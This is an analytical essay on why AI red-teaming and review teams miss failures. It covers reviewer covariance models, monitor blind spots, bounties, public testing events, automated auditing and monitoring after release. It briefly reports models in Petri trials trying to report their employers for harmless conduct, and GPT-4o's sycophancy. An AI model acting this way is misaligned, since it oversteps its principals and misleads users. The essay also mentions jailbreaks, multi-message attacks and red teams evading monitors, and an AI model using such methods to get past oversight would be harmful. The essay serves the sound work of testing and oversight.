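What overseers worry about may depend more on what they are responsible for than on what they know. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, says that experts see risks much as the public does, except for the risks they have to manage, which they rate as drastically smaller. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) describes a study in which specialists in nuclear waste and radiation rated every nuclear technology as low-risk, but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, as high as the public did.

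The specialists may have been right both times, even though their judgements look biased in favour of their own industry, because radon in homes does cause lung cancer and they knew what safeguards nuclear plants had. Sjöberg has also suggested that some experts choose their career partly because of an opinion they already held about a risk. People who think AI is safe may go to work on building it, while those who think it is dangerous go into safety research. Each group's experience would then seem to confirm what it already believed. If the pattern holds for AI, a developer's staff will tend to underrate the failures of their own product, and outside safety researchers may overrate them.

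Specialisation is easier to defend when someone else covers what the specialist leaves out. Google DeepMind's safety plan sets structural risks aside because a developer can rarely address them alone, which is reasonable if a regulator or another organisation takes them on. A manager can check for gaps by asking each reviewer what they don't look for and who does. A reviewer may have excellent reasons to study only prompt injection, but if nobody at the company reads long conversations, the company will miss the failures in them.

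## How much do several reviewers miss between them?

A failure that one specialist misses does little harm if a colleague catches it. How often that happens depends on how good each reviewer is and whether they tend to miss the same failures. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) worked out the mathematics for software faults, and the same reasoning applies to AI failures.

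In their model, each reviewer has some chance of finding each failure, high for some failures and low for others. Reviewers work separately, so one reviewer's luck with a particular failure doesn't affect the other's. The share of failures that both miss is then

share both miss = (1 − p̄₁) × (1 − p̄₂) + cov,

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the two reviewers' average chances of finding a failure, and cov is the covariance of their chances of missing one. To calculate the covariance, take each failure in turn, work out how far each reviewer's chance of missing it lies above or below that reviewer's average, and multiply the two differences. The covariance is the average of these products. It is positive if the same failures tend to be hard for both reviewers, and negative if the failures that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

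If two reviewers have identical strengths and weaknesses, the covariance equals the variance of their chance of missing a failure, and a variance is never negative. So they will miss more between them than the first term suggests, unless every failure is equally hard to find. When one reviewer misses a failure, it was probably a hard one, so the other will probably miss it too. The idea comes from research on backup software, where experiments showed that programs written by separate teams often failed together, though engineers had hoped they would fail independently. Some situations, such as landing an aircraft in turbulent wind, are probably hard for any team to program for.

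### A hundred failures

Suppose a chatbot has 100 failures, 50 technical and 50 structural. A reviewer with the technical frame has an 80 percent chance of finding each technical failure and a 10 percent chance of finding each structural one. For a reviewer with the structural frame, the chances are reversed. These percentages are invented. The table shows how many failures different teams would find on average.

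| Team | Technical failures found | Structural failures found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One technical reviewer | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Two technical reviewers | 48 | 9.5 | 57.5 |
| Two generalists who find 45% of each kind | 34.9 | 34.9 | 69.8 |
| One technical and one structural reviewer | 41 | 41 | 82 |
| Ten technical reviewers | 50 | 32.6 | 82.6 |

Every reviewer in the table would find 45 failures alone, so the pairs differ only because of the covariance between their two reviewers' chances of missing a failure. A technical reviewer's chance of missing a failure is 0.2 for technical failures and 0.9 for structural ones, which averages 0.55. Each figure is 0.35 from the average, so the covariance for two technical reviewers is 0.35², or 0.1225, and they both miss 0.55² + 0.1225 = 0.425 of the failures. If one reviewer is technical and the other structural, one's chance of missing a failure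 is 0.35 above average whenever the other's is 0.35 below. Their covariance is −0.1225, and they both miss only 0.18 of the failures. Generalists are equally likely to miss every failure, so their covariance is zero.

A company would need ten technical reviewers to match one reviewer of each kind, and the ten would still miss about a third of the structural failures. This illustrates the weak claim about threat models, that reviewers can make up for the wrong frame, but only with much more work. Under the strong claim, no number of technical reviewers would catch more than 50 failures.

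The mixed pair is also the safer choice for a company that doesn't know what kinds of failure its system has. It misses 18 percent of each kind, so it misses 18 percent of the total whatever the proportions. Two technical reviewers do better only if more than about 82 percent of the failures are technical. The same reasoning applies to harm, because Littlewood and colleagues show that the formula still works when each fault is weighted by the trouble it causes. If structural failures did three quarters of the harm, two technical reviewers would miss the failures behind 62 percent of it.

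But a different frame doesn't make up for a lack of skill. Suppose the structural reviewer finds only 20 percent of the structural failures and 10 percent of the technical ones. The covariance with the technical reviewer is still slightly negative, yet the pair finds only 55 failures, fewer than two technical reviewers would. In this example, a structural reviewer has to find at least 26 percent of the structural failures to be a better second hire than another technical reviewer.

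Littlewood and colleagues prove that if two reviewers of one kind would do as well as two of another, one of each will do better. A manager who has no idea which kind is better should therefore mix them.

### Checkers and testers

Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to an earlier experiment on railway signalling. Psychologists had taught computer science students the basics of signalling, then trained half of them to check code by reading it and half to test it by running it. The students examined two simulated programs, each with eight planted faults. After some exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

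| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if their misses were unrelated | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, even though testers did worse than checkers. On Program 2, the two methods complemented each other. Of the testers, 94 percent missed one fault that only 15 percent of the checkers missed, while 81 percent of the checkers missed another fault that only 28 percent of the testers missed. On Program 1, the covariance was slightly positive, but mixing still helped.

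The figures for pairs are calculated from how often individuals missed each fault, since nobody in the experiment worked in a pair. The experimenters planted only faults that either method could in principle detect, so the results may understate how much a single method would miss in a real program.

Littlewood and colleagues also describe a hypothetical program with a different mix of faults, where two testers miss slightly less than a mixed pair (19.2 percent against 19.4). That comparison is doubtful because it treats all faults of one type as equally hard to find. The paper explains that this assumption makes pairs using the same method look better than they are.

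### Why overlap is a poor guide

Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many failures there are to find. One common way to estimate a hidden total comes from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A test manager can do the same with two reviewers' lists. If the first reviewer reports n₁ failures, the second reports n₂ and m appear on both lists, the capture-recapture estimate is

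estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m.

The second reviewer found m of the n₁ failures that the first reviewer found, a rate of m/n₁. If the second reviewer found failures that the first missed at the same rate, the total number of failures is n₂, the number the second reviewer found, divided by m/n₁.

In the example with 100 failures, two technical reviewers find 45 each and have 32.5 in common on average, which gives an estimate of 62 failures in total. One technical and one structural reviewer also find 45 each but have only 8 in common, so the estimate is 253. A manager who trusted these estimates would think the two technical reviewers had found 92 percent of the failures and the mixed pair only 32 percent. The true figures are 57.5 and 82 percent, so the manager would be more confident in the pair that found fewer failures.

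The error comes from the same covariance as before. On average, the estimate is roughly

true total × p̄₁p̄₂ / (p̄₁p̄₂ + cov),

which is right only if the covariance is zero. Reviewers with the same strengths can't have a negative covariance, so apart from luck their estimate is a minimum: there are at least 62 failures, and perhaps many more. An estimate from reviewers with different frames could be too high or too low.

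Now suppose the chatbot has another 50 failures that neither frame can reveal. The reviewers' lists stay the same, so the estimates are still 62 and 253. But the two technical reviewers have now found only 38 percent of the failures, and the mixed pair 55 percent. Nobody could detect this change from the lists alone, whatever calculation they used.

This makes some of the earlier results harder to interpret. Elder's four testing methods found very few of the same weaknesses, which could mean that OpenMRS contained far more weaknesses than anyone found, or just that each method suited different weaknesses. The two main AI incident databases share news coverage, so an estimate of total incidents based on their overlap would probably be too low.

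### Failures outside everyone's view

Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that reviewers can't discover by themselves that they are missing something, at least from what they perceive. Mahran describes each observer by which inputs it can tell apart, and assumes that everything an observer does, including what it reports about itself, depends only on what it perceives. If two inputs look the same to an observer, its report will be the same for both, so the report can't show that they differ.

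One of Mahran's examples is a judge that grades worked solutions by looking only at the final answer. It can't tell a sound solution from a flawed one if both end in 7, and neither could ten copies of it. Adding a second judge that read only the reasoning would let the pair tell the two solutions apart. In general, adding a monitor lets a team distinguish more only if the new monitor separates two inputs that no existing member separates.

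Companies often use AI models to judge other models' outputs, and Mahran applies the theory to these judges. Asking one model several times adds no new distinctions. Asking several different models may add few, because leading models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, according to evidence Mahran cites.

Mahran's theory leaves out ordinary lapses. It implies that a second technical reviewer who can draw only the same distinctions as the first adds nothing, but in the example above the second reviewer raises the number of failures found from 45 to 57.5. Mahran acknowledges that averaging several verdicts from one AI judge can help for similar reasons. The main results also assume that the observer keeps no memory from one input to the next and that any two inputs are either perfectly distinguishable or indistinguishable.

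A bigger difficulty is that many blind spots involve things the reviewer was able to perceive. The radiologists who missed a breast mass could presumably have told a scan with the mass from one without it if asked. Mahran counts a system that can copy its input as telling every input apart, and treats its wrong answers as failures of competence. Language models can usually copy their input, so a model that reads a transcript and overlooks a failure in it would have no blind spot in this sense. The theorem applies most clearly when a rubric or a data pipeline discards the relevant information before anyone judges it.

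Mahran also writes that an agent can learn of a blind spot only from another agent that can make the missing distinction. This seems too strong. A person who grades only final answers can't tell which solutions are flawed, but can easily work out that the rubric ignores the reasoning. Similarly, a red team can read its own test plan and notice that it omits long conversations.

Whether a blind spot is cheap to fix depends on whether the evidence already exists. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, says a system's measurements are blind to a failure if they all look normal while it is happening. The blindness is "incidental" if a monitor using the signals already available would have caught the failure but nobody had set one up, such as a filter for personal data in a chatbot's answers. It is "structural" if no use of those signals could have revealed the failure, so that people need a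 new kind of measurement. (This has nothing to do with the structural frame.)

By this definition, OpenAI's failure to catch the flattering version of GPT-4o was incidental, because the company could have run a sycophancy test on the model it already had. Emotional reliance is closer to the other kind, because it doesn't show in single replies and OpenAI's researchers learned about it by asking people.

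The line between structural and incidental blindness is less clear than the definition suggests. Bajaj's main example of structural blindness is a bug in a popular library for training language models. The bug corrupted the training signal while the usual progress charts looked healthy. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. Anyone could have made that comparison, so the blindness looks incidental unless "available signals" means only the charts. A company could call any failure undetectable by defining "available signals" narrowly enough.

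Bajaj also reports that 19 of 36 public incidents were "silent", meaning that no alarm went off and people learned of them through an audit, a review or a complaint. Since all 36 became public, they can't show how many failures stay hidden. The paper also classifies operational failures inconsistently, as silent by definition in the abstract but as "delayed" in a table, and all six examples in that category are invented.

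### Does diversity beat ability?

A well-known theorem appears to support mixed teams much more generally. Lu Hong and Scott Page presented it, with a computer simulation, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). People have since cited the result to support university diversity policies, in a brief to the US Supreme Court, and in arguments that democracies make better decisions than experts.

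The simulation represents a problem as a ring of 2,000 points with random heights, where a higher point is a better answer. Each problem solver has three step lengths, such as 12, 4 and 5, and moves forward whenever one of its steps leads to a higher point. When one member of a group gets stuck, the next continues from the same place. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation with 1,320 problem solvers on 1,000 random rings in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Nine solvers chosen at random beat the nine best individuals 97.6 percent of the time, although the average margin was small (94.8 against 92.5 out of 100). The best individuals had similar step lengths, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

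The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck short of the best answer, but that another solver in the pool can always make progress from there. It also assumes that one solver is better than all the others and that there are unlimited copies of each solver. Under these assumptions, a large enough random group will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the best performers.

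Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is close to a restatement of its assumptions. Thompson illustrated the proof with six solvers and a die. The random group comes from fifty rolls, which will almost certainly pick each solver at least once, so this group always finds the best answer. The "best fifty" come from ten thousand rolls, which will pick the best solver far more than fifty times, so they are fifty copies of that solver and do no better than that solver alone. An employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant. Thompson also found that the theorem needs an extra condition, that no two answers are equally good.

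Thompson thought the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. In a rerun, groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median random group. In replies to Thompson, Grim and colleagues reported that other kinds of diverse groups regularly beat random ones, Page showed that the missing condition is easy to add, and Kuehn argued that Thompson's remaining points don't seriously undermine political theorists' use of the result.

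Repairing the theorem doesn't make it widely applicable. On a random ring, doing well on one problem doesn't predict doing well on the next, so the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points similar in height, some solvers did consistently well across problems, and groups of these experts usually beat more diverse groups. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, proves a rival theorem without copies in which ability beats diversity. That result depends on its own assumptions, though Romaniega considers them more realistic. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when.

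A modest version of Hong and Page's idea holds for reviewing AI. The best individual reviewers don't always make the best team, because they may all miss the same things. Littlewood's formula implies this without relying on copies of the same reviewer, and it also shows how much skill a company can trade for a different perspective without making the team worse. Hong and Page's theorem gives no reassurance about failures that the whole team overlooks, because it assumes that someone in the pool can always make progress.

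Reviewing also differs from problem solving in how people combine their work. Page's *Making the Difference* attributes the benefits of diversity to superadditivity, meaning that different tools achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone. Reviewers who just pool their lists can't get this benefit, since two people who find 45 failures each can't have more than 90 between them. They might get it by building on each other's findings. A technical reviewer who discovers that a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations could tell a structural reviewer, who would then ask which users have such conversations and what happens to them. Littlewood's formula doesn't account for this collaboration because it assumes that reviewers work separately.

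A mixed team also loses its advantage if the company discards anything that only one person reports. If a failure counts only when both reviewers find it independently, two technical reviewers would confirm 32.5 of the 100 failures, and one reviewer of each kind would confirm only 8. The company could instead show each reviewer the other's findings and ask whether they agree. That should settle clear errors such as a wrong refund deadline, but not disputes over whether a polite, accurate reply is a failure. Hong and Page's model can't help with such disputes, because all its problem solvers agree on which answers are better.

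## What widens coverage, and what does it cost?

An organisation can catch more failures by hiring reviewers with different frames, changing what its existing testers do, inviting outsiders to report failures, or searching the records of real use. Each remedy helps with only some of the five steps to noticing a failure. For example, a better search achieves little if nobody reads the resulting report, and improving the reporting form doesn't help with a failure that nobody has recognised.

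In the table, "yes" means that the remedy has exposed at least one failure that earlier checks missed, not that it does so reliably.

| Remedy | Steps it mainly helps | Has it exposed missed failures? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated instructions | Probing | Suggestive evidence | Confines experts |
| Public red-teaming events | Probing, recognition | Suggestive evidence | Judging the reports |
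| Bounties | Probing, recording | Yes | Rewards and sorting |
| Shared reporting forms | Recording, reaching someone who can act | Not yet measured | More reports to sort |
| Automated auditing | Probing, elicitation | Yes | Mistakes by the software that judges |
| Clustering of real conversations | Probing, recognition | Yes | Loses rare cases and detail |
| Monitoring after release | Elicitation, recognition | Yes | The harm may come first |
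| Testing organisations and social conditions | Probing | Mostly argument | Hard to repeat or act on |

### Instructions built from parts

In STAR, the Google DeepMind exercise that compared group members with outsiders, a program wrote each tester's instructions by filling a template with random values: a rule to break, how hard to push (low, medium or high), and a use such as information search or entertainment. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, it added a race, a gender or a combination of the two. A tester might be told to use the chatbot for entertainment and push it gently to stereotype Black women. Testers chose their own topic before they began.

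Random combinations of instructions lead testers to try attacks they might not have chosen. STAR's attacks were spread fairly evenly over the targeted groups, except for a few groups from which the researchers could not recruit enough people. The method also lets researchers work out afterwards which parts of the instructions mattered. Weidinger and colleagues found no single race or gender about which the chatbot was significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes. But combinations of race and gender had a significant effect (p = 0.004 for hate speech and 0.016 for stereotypes), and the chatbot was more likely to stereotype women of colour than white men. A team that checked race and gender separately would probably have missed this, much as overall accuracy hid the errors in face classification.

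That is good evidence for analysing combinations but weaker evidence for generated instructions, because no second team tested the same chatbot however it chose.

The number of conversations can also grow quickly. Ten rules, three levels of pressure, five uses and twelve groups make 1,800 combinations, and twenty conversations for each would total 36,000, over four times as many as STAR collected. A team that only wants the average effect of each part needs far fewer. Testers' attention is another limit, and the researchers stopped at five parts. They expect specialists to find it harder to use their expertise under such instructions, and suggest offering the instructions to them as a starting point. A doctor who suspects that a chatbot gets children's doses wrong should be free to pursue that.

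A generator can only combine what someone has put into it. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. One practitioner said that testers with a list of harms "often lean back on that list", even when the organisers encourage them to go beyond it. Singh and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions suit a search for unknown harms, while specific instructions suit known ones.

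The comparison with users' complaints complicates this, since testers with more freedom drifted towards crime and passwords. Open instructions allow people to look elsewhere but give them no particular reason to. A team could generate most of its instructions and reserve some sessions for harms not on the list.

### Opening the test to the public

Most people who can test AI systems at scale work for the companies that build them. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three attempts to recruit testers more widely, including the 2024 Singapore challenge. For another, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence worked with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in autumn 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 did. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser to make mistakes,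 and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers.

Looking for spoilers and bad travel plans, rather than bombs and passwords, shows that a public exercise can cover failures that involve no malicious user. But the organisers chose these failures, not the public. They then picked the 30 highest scorers to test office software in person at a security conference, using six set categories of risk. Kennedy and colleagues say this produced a team with a broad range of backgrounds. Selecting by score still favours people who are good at producing the listed failures, and they may not be the people most likely to notice other kinds.

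Kennedy and colleagues argue that such events give meaningful results, but they report few in their short paper and don't compare them with what the developers' own tests had found. Singapore's exercise, in which the Indian team raised the issue of caste, offers better evidence that outsiders bring new concerns.

Participants have mixed feelings about these events. One community college student at DEF CON told Singh and colleagues that companies might be "just harvesting data". A participant at another event, in Tulsa, thought beginners were getting too much at once and compared it to feeding caviar to a baby. Singh and colleagues also object that the public usually tests only finished systems, after developers have made the most important decisions.

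Somebody also has to judge what the public reports. In Singapore, annotators rejected many of the participants' reports. Some were probably false alarms, and others may have been failures the annotators didn't recognise.

Even an accepted report is only one example. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that staff next look for similar cases and check whether the pattern matches a harm they already know. If it doesn't, someone has to define a new label, which the practitioner called "excruciatingly long" work. New kinds of failure are the slowest to process, even though finding them is the main reason to invite the public.

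### Paying people who find failures

A bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting faults, can find failures that a developer's own tests missed. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes for finding bias in its image-cropping software, which its researchers had already checked for differences by race and gender. The winning entry showed that the software favoured faces that looked young and slim, and another entrant found that it favoured Latin script over Arabic.

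Bounty programmes usually pay only for faults nobody has reported before, which gives people a reason to search where others have not. The organiser still decides who may enter, which faults count and whether anyone can publish the results. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) lists these among the main design choices.

Most companies set a narrower scope than Twitter did. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36 percent had no public channel for reports, and only 18 percent had a policy that mentioned AI-specific faults. The table shows how often those policies accept or exclude some common types of fault.

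| Type of fault | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but they fit the security frame well. Companies usually welcome reports about stolen data or models, but are much less keen on reports that a chatbot tells users something false or harmful. Yet most of the 320 public incidents that Piao and colleagues compared with the policies were about content safety.

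Google's policy excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that each one affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be infeasible. Other companies exclude faults with no measurable effect on security. A security team can't patch every false statement, and some companies accept reports of them through another channel without a reward. But these exclusions probably lead testers who want to be paid to look for other kinds of faults.

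In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate bounty for safety and abuse problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bounty program*, the program excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language, though OpenAI runs private bounties for particular harms, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they have "direct paths to user harm and actionable, discrete remediation steps". The program covers more than a security bounty does, but a report that users are gradually losing touch with their friends would have trouble meeting either condition.

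### Getting a report to the right people

Someone who finds a failure often doesn't know where to report it. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about existing channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

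Reporting can also be legally risky. Singh and colleagues note that US law doesn't protect people who test AI models in good faith. A company could suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service. Some companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67 percent of the policies that mention AI faults, but in only 18 percent of the others. The threat of a lawsuit probably matters most to people who test in their spare time, without an employer's lawyers to defend them, so removing it could also change who looks for failures.

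Even a successful report may help only one company. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* describes researchers who found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same weakness.

FLARE-AI is a single form meant to prevent this. It accepts any flaw, whether or not anyone has been harmed or an attacker is involved, so a reporter doesn't have to fit a worrying conversation into a company's definition of a vulnerability. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

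- whether the flaw has already caused harm
- whether someone with bad intent could use it
- whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal to submit and needs a different route

The form's later questions depend on earlier answers, and only six fields are required. The reporter can send the same report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases.

The form should help people record a failure and get it to those who can act, but it won't make anyone look for one. Broader intake also means more sorting, which is why the companies and agencies receiving reports wanted longer forms, while the people filing them wanted shorter ones. So far, security researchers have used prototypes to file flaws they had already found, and their comments led to improvements. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether people report more flaws with the form or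 whether companies fix them sooner.

### Letting software search

A program can try far more prompts than a person can. Singh and colleagues describe an early experiment at Google DeepMind in which one language model wrote prompts, another answered them, and a classifier picked out offensive replies. The results led the researchers to one offensive joke that appeared hundreds of times in the training data. A small team of human testers could easily have missed it. But a classifier trained to find offensive language won't flag a polite answer that is dangerous.

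Anthropic's Petri, released as open-source software in October 2025, allows a more open-ended search. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an AI agent discovering wrongdoing at work. One model plays the users and supplies tool results, adapting as the conversation develops, and another scores the transcript. In early trials, some models tried to report their employers for explicitly harmless conduct, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A fixed list of harmful requests would not have revealed this. But the researcher still supplies the opening situation, and the scoring categories limit which behaviour stands out in thousands of transcripts.

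Singh and colleagues' interviewees generally wanted people to check such results. One doubted that models would ever match the coverage of human testers, and another asked how anyone could trust the attacking model to do its job. Both worries are reasonable, but neither is an argument against using software alongside people, because a human team and an automated one will probably miss somewhat different failures.

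### Learning from real conversations

Developers can also start from what users do. With Clio, a tool Anthropic described in December 2024, a language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar ones, and the model describes each group without personal details. Staff can look for surprising groups without first deciding which harm to search for. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation had looked like abuse, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would probably have let them all pass.

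To protect privacy, Clio leaves out groups that are too small, so staff may miss a failure that affects five people, however serious it is. A summary can also omit the detail that matters, such as one false sentence in a long, otherwise helpful answer. And staff can see from a group of conversations about loneliness that users discuss it, but not whether the chatbot is making them lonelier.

Monitoring after release can come closer to answering that question if it follows conversations over time. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight et al., 2025) recommends judging whole conversations instead of single replies, and checking whether the same user keeps making harmful requests. A company can then ban the user or add a safeguard. The paper also recommends that red teams attack the monitor by trying to complete a harmful task without setting it off.

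Some failures that tests missed have come to light after release. Users complained about the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and OpenAI later estimated how many of its users showed signs of emotional attachment. In both cases, people were already using the product. Monitoring after release therefore suits harms that a company can stop early or reverse, but it is a poor substitute for testing when a single answer could do catastrophic damage.

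Some effects may never appear in a conversation log. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes immediate effects, such as whether an answer is accurate, from longer-term ones, such as changes in how people behave or work. It calls for more field testing, which studies people using AI in ordinary settings. OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab measured some longer-term effects, such as emotional reliance. Such studies are slow, though, and a company may replace the model before one ends.

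### Focused or broad?

People who study red teaming disagree about how broad it should be. Wang and colleagues, at the AI data company Scale AI, want testers to prioritize checking products against clear safety specifications and imitating realistic attackers over testing for abstract social biases or ethical principles.

The best argument for testing against a written specification is that testers can't recognise a failure without knowing what a product is for. A chatbot for novelists may need to write about crime, while a mathematics tutor for children probably shouldn't. A specification settles many such disputes in advance and lets another team repeat the test. GPT-4o is an example of a case where this would have helped. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so testing every item in it would have exposed the model's sycophancy before launch.

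More realistic tests can also widen the search for failures. Much research looks for a single message that makes a chatbot break its rules, but real users hold long conversations. Wang and colleagues point out that models trained to resist single-message attacks remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages.

Because the company writes the specification, it could define a harm it benefits from as a success. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may benefit from an addictive product that is unhealthy for some of its users. They reply that testers should also probe for harms beyond the specification and report gaps in it. This is a good answer, but it requires at least some testers to use an idea of harm that didn't come from the company, which is much of what advocates of broader testing want.

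Wang and colleagues also consider the view that researchers should judge AI against a common standard of harm, whatever each company's policy. They object that people don't agree on what is harmful. That is true, but using a company's specification only settles whose view counts in the test, and the disagreement remains.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues that AI red teaming should be treated as a branch of cybersecurity. Attackers use the easiest way in, whether that is the model or the ordinary software around it. Yet a review of published work found that none of 69 papers on cyber red teams reported attacking an AI component, and none of 99 on AI red teams reported scanning for weaknesses or exploiting conventional software. Combining the two kinds of red teaming would cover more of the system. Security teams also agree in advance on rules of engagement, which set out the scope, the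 legal protections and who must fix or disclose what the team finds.

Opponents answer that AI differs too much from ordinary software, and that security procedures would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly. The paper replies that attackers don't care about the distinction. This is convincing for attacks, but it doesn't help with failures that involve no attacker. The paper advises teams to consult psychologists or sociologists if an engagement's goals include testing for harm to people's wellbeing. But someone has to include that testing in the goals first, and the paper also tells teams to define a specific threat model and "adhere to it closely". A team that followed this advice strictly would have little reason to report failures outside its threat model.

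Singh and colleagues want red teams to examine the organisation that builds a system and the society that uses it. They draw on the history of red teaming outside AI, which includes questioning an organisation's plans as well as attacking its defences. In a pre-mortem, for example, a team imagines that a plan has already failed and asks why. One security practitioner said the aim of the work had been to persuade clients to assess their risks, not to attack models.

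In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) propose starting red teaming before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continuing until the company retires the system. They want lawyers, managers and ethicists to take part as well as engineers. The strongest support for this comes from accidents. In the Uber case, a reviewer who asked the engineers what might go wrong and what they were afraid of could have learned that they felt pressure to disable the emergency brake, which tests of the car's vision software could not have shown.

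The practical objection is that such a review produces no score, is hard for others to repeat and may recommend changes that nobody can make. It also needs access to managers, who can refuse or pressure the reviewers, as some did in Ren and colleagues' interviews. None of the works that call for this kind of review tested whether it finds failures that prompting a model would miss, and they rely instead on interviews, history and argument.

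The two sides disagree more about which tests should come first than about which are useful, and the right order depends partly on how close the launch is. A company with one week left should probably test whether its product follows the specification, because it can still fix a reply that breaks a rule. That week is a bad time to ask whether the product should exist, a question that causes very little disruption at the start of the project.

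### What breadth costs

With a fixed number of sessions, a broader search leaves fewer for each kind of failure. Suppose a team has 200 sessions, and each has a 2 percent chance of finding any given failure of the kind it targets and no chance of finding other kinds. If every session targets the same kind, the team has about a 98 percent chance of finding each failure of that kind. If the team divides the sessions equally among four kinds, it has about a 64 percent chance of finding each failure of any of the four.

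But if there are ten failures of each kind, the team would find about 25 in total instead of ten, because in the last sessions on a single kind, testers mostly find failures they have already seen. Concentrating everything on one kind is better only if its failures matter more than about five and a half times as much as the others. Failures that could help someone build a biological weapon may well matter that much. The example also assumes that testers are equally good at all four kinds. A specialist who switches to an unfamiliar subject will do worse, so a company that widens its testing may also need different testers.

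Adding monitors also adds false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would flag about 1,000 out of 100,000. Ten such monitors, each looking for a different harm and making unrelated mistakes, would together flag about 9,600. Somebody has to read these, and a reader who sees mostly false alarms may start to miss the real failures, as radiologists do when cancers are rare.

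More findings can also slow decisions. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that choosing to measure one harm first delays measuring and fixing the others. The fixes may need testing too. To reduce stereotypes in generated pictures, developers have quietly added a race or gender to users' requests, and Singh and colleagues trace Google's embarrassing pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers to this strategy.

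Some findings never reach anyone who will act on them. Organisations rarely told the outside red-teamers in Singh's study what had happened to their reports. One tester had heard that the developers might update their filters or content policy, but never learned whether they did. An engineer who trained models complained that the people who know how to reduce harm work far from the point of use, where the people with the power to reduce it work.

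A company can decide before testing who must respond to each kind of finding, and require that person to fix the problem or explain in writing why not. This costs much less than another round of testing. OpenAI's expert testers sensed something was wrong with GPT-4o, but OpenAI went ahead with the launch.
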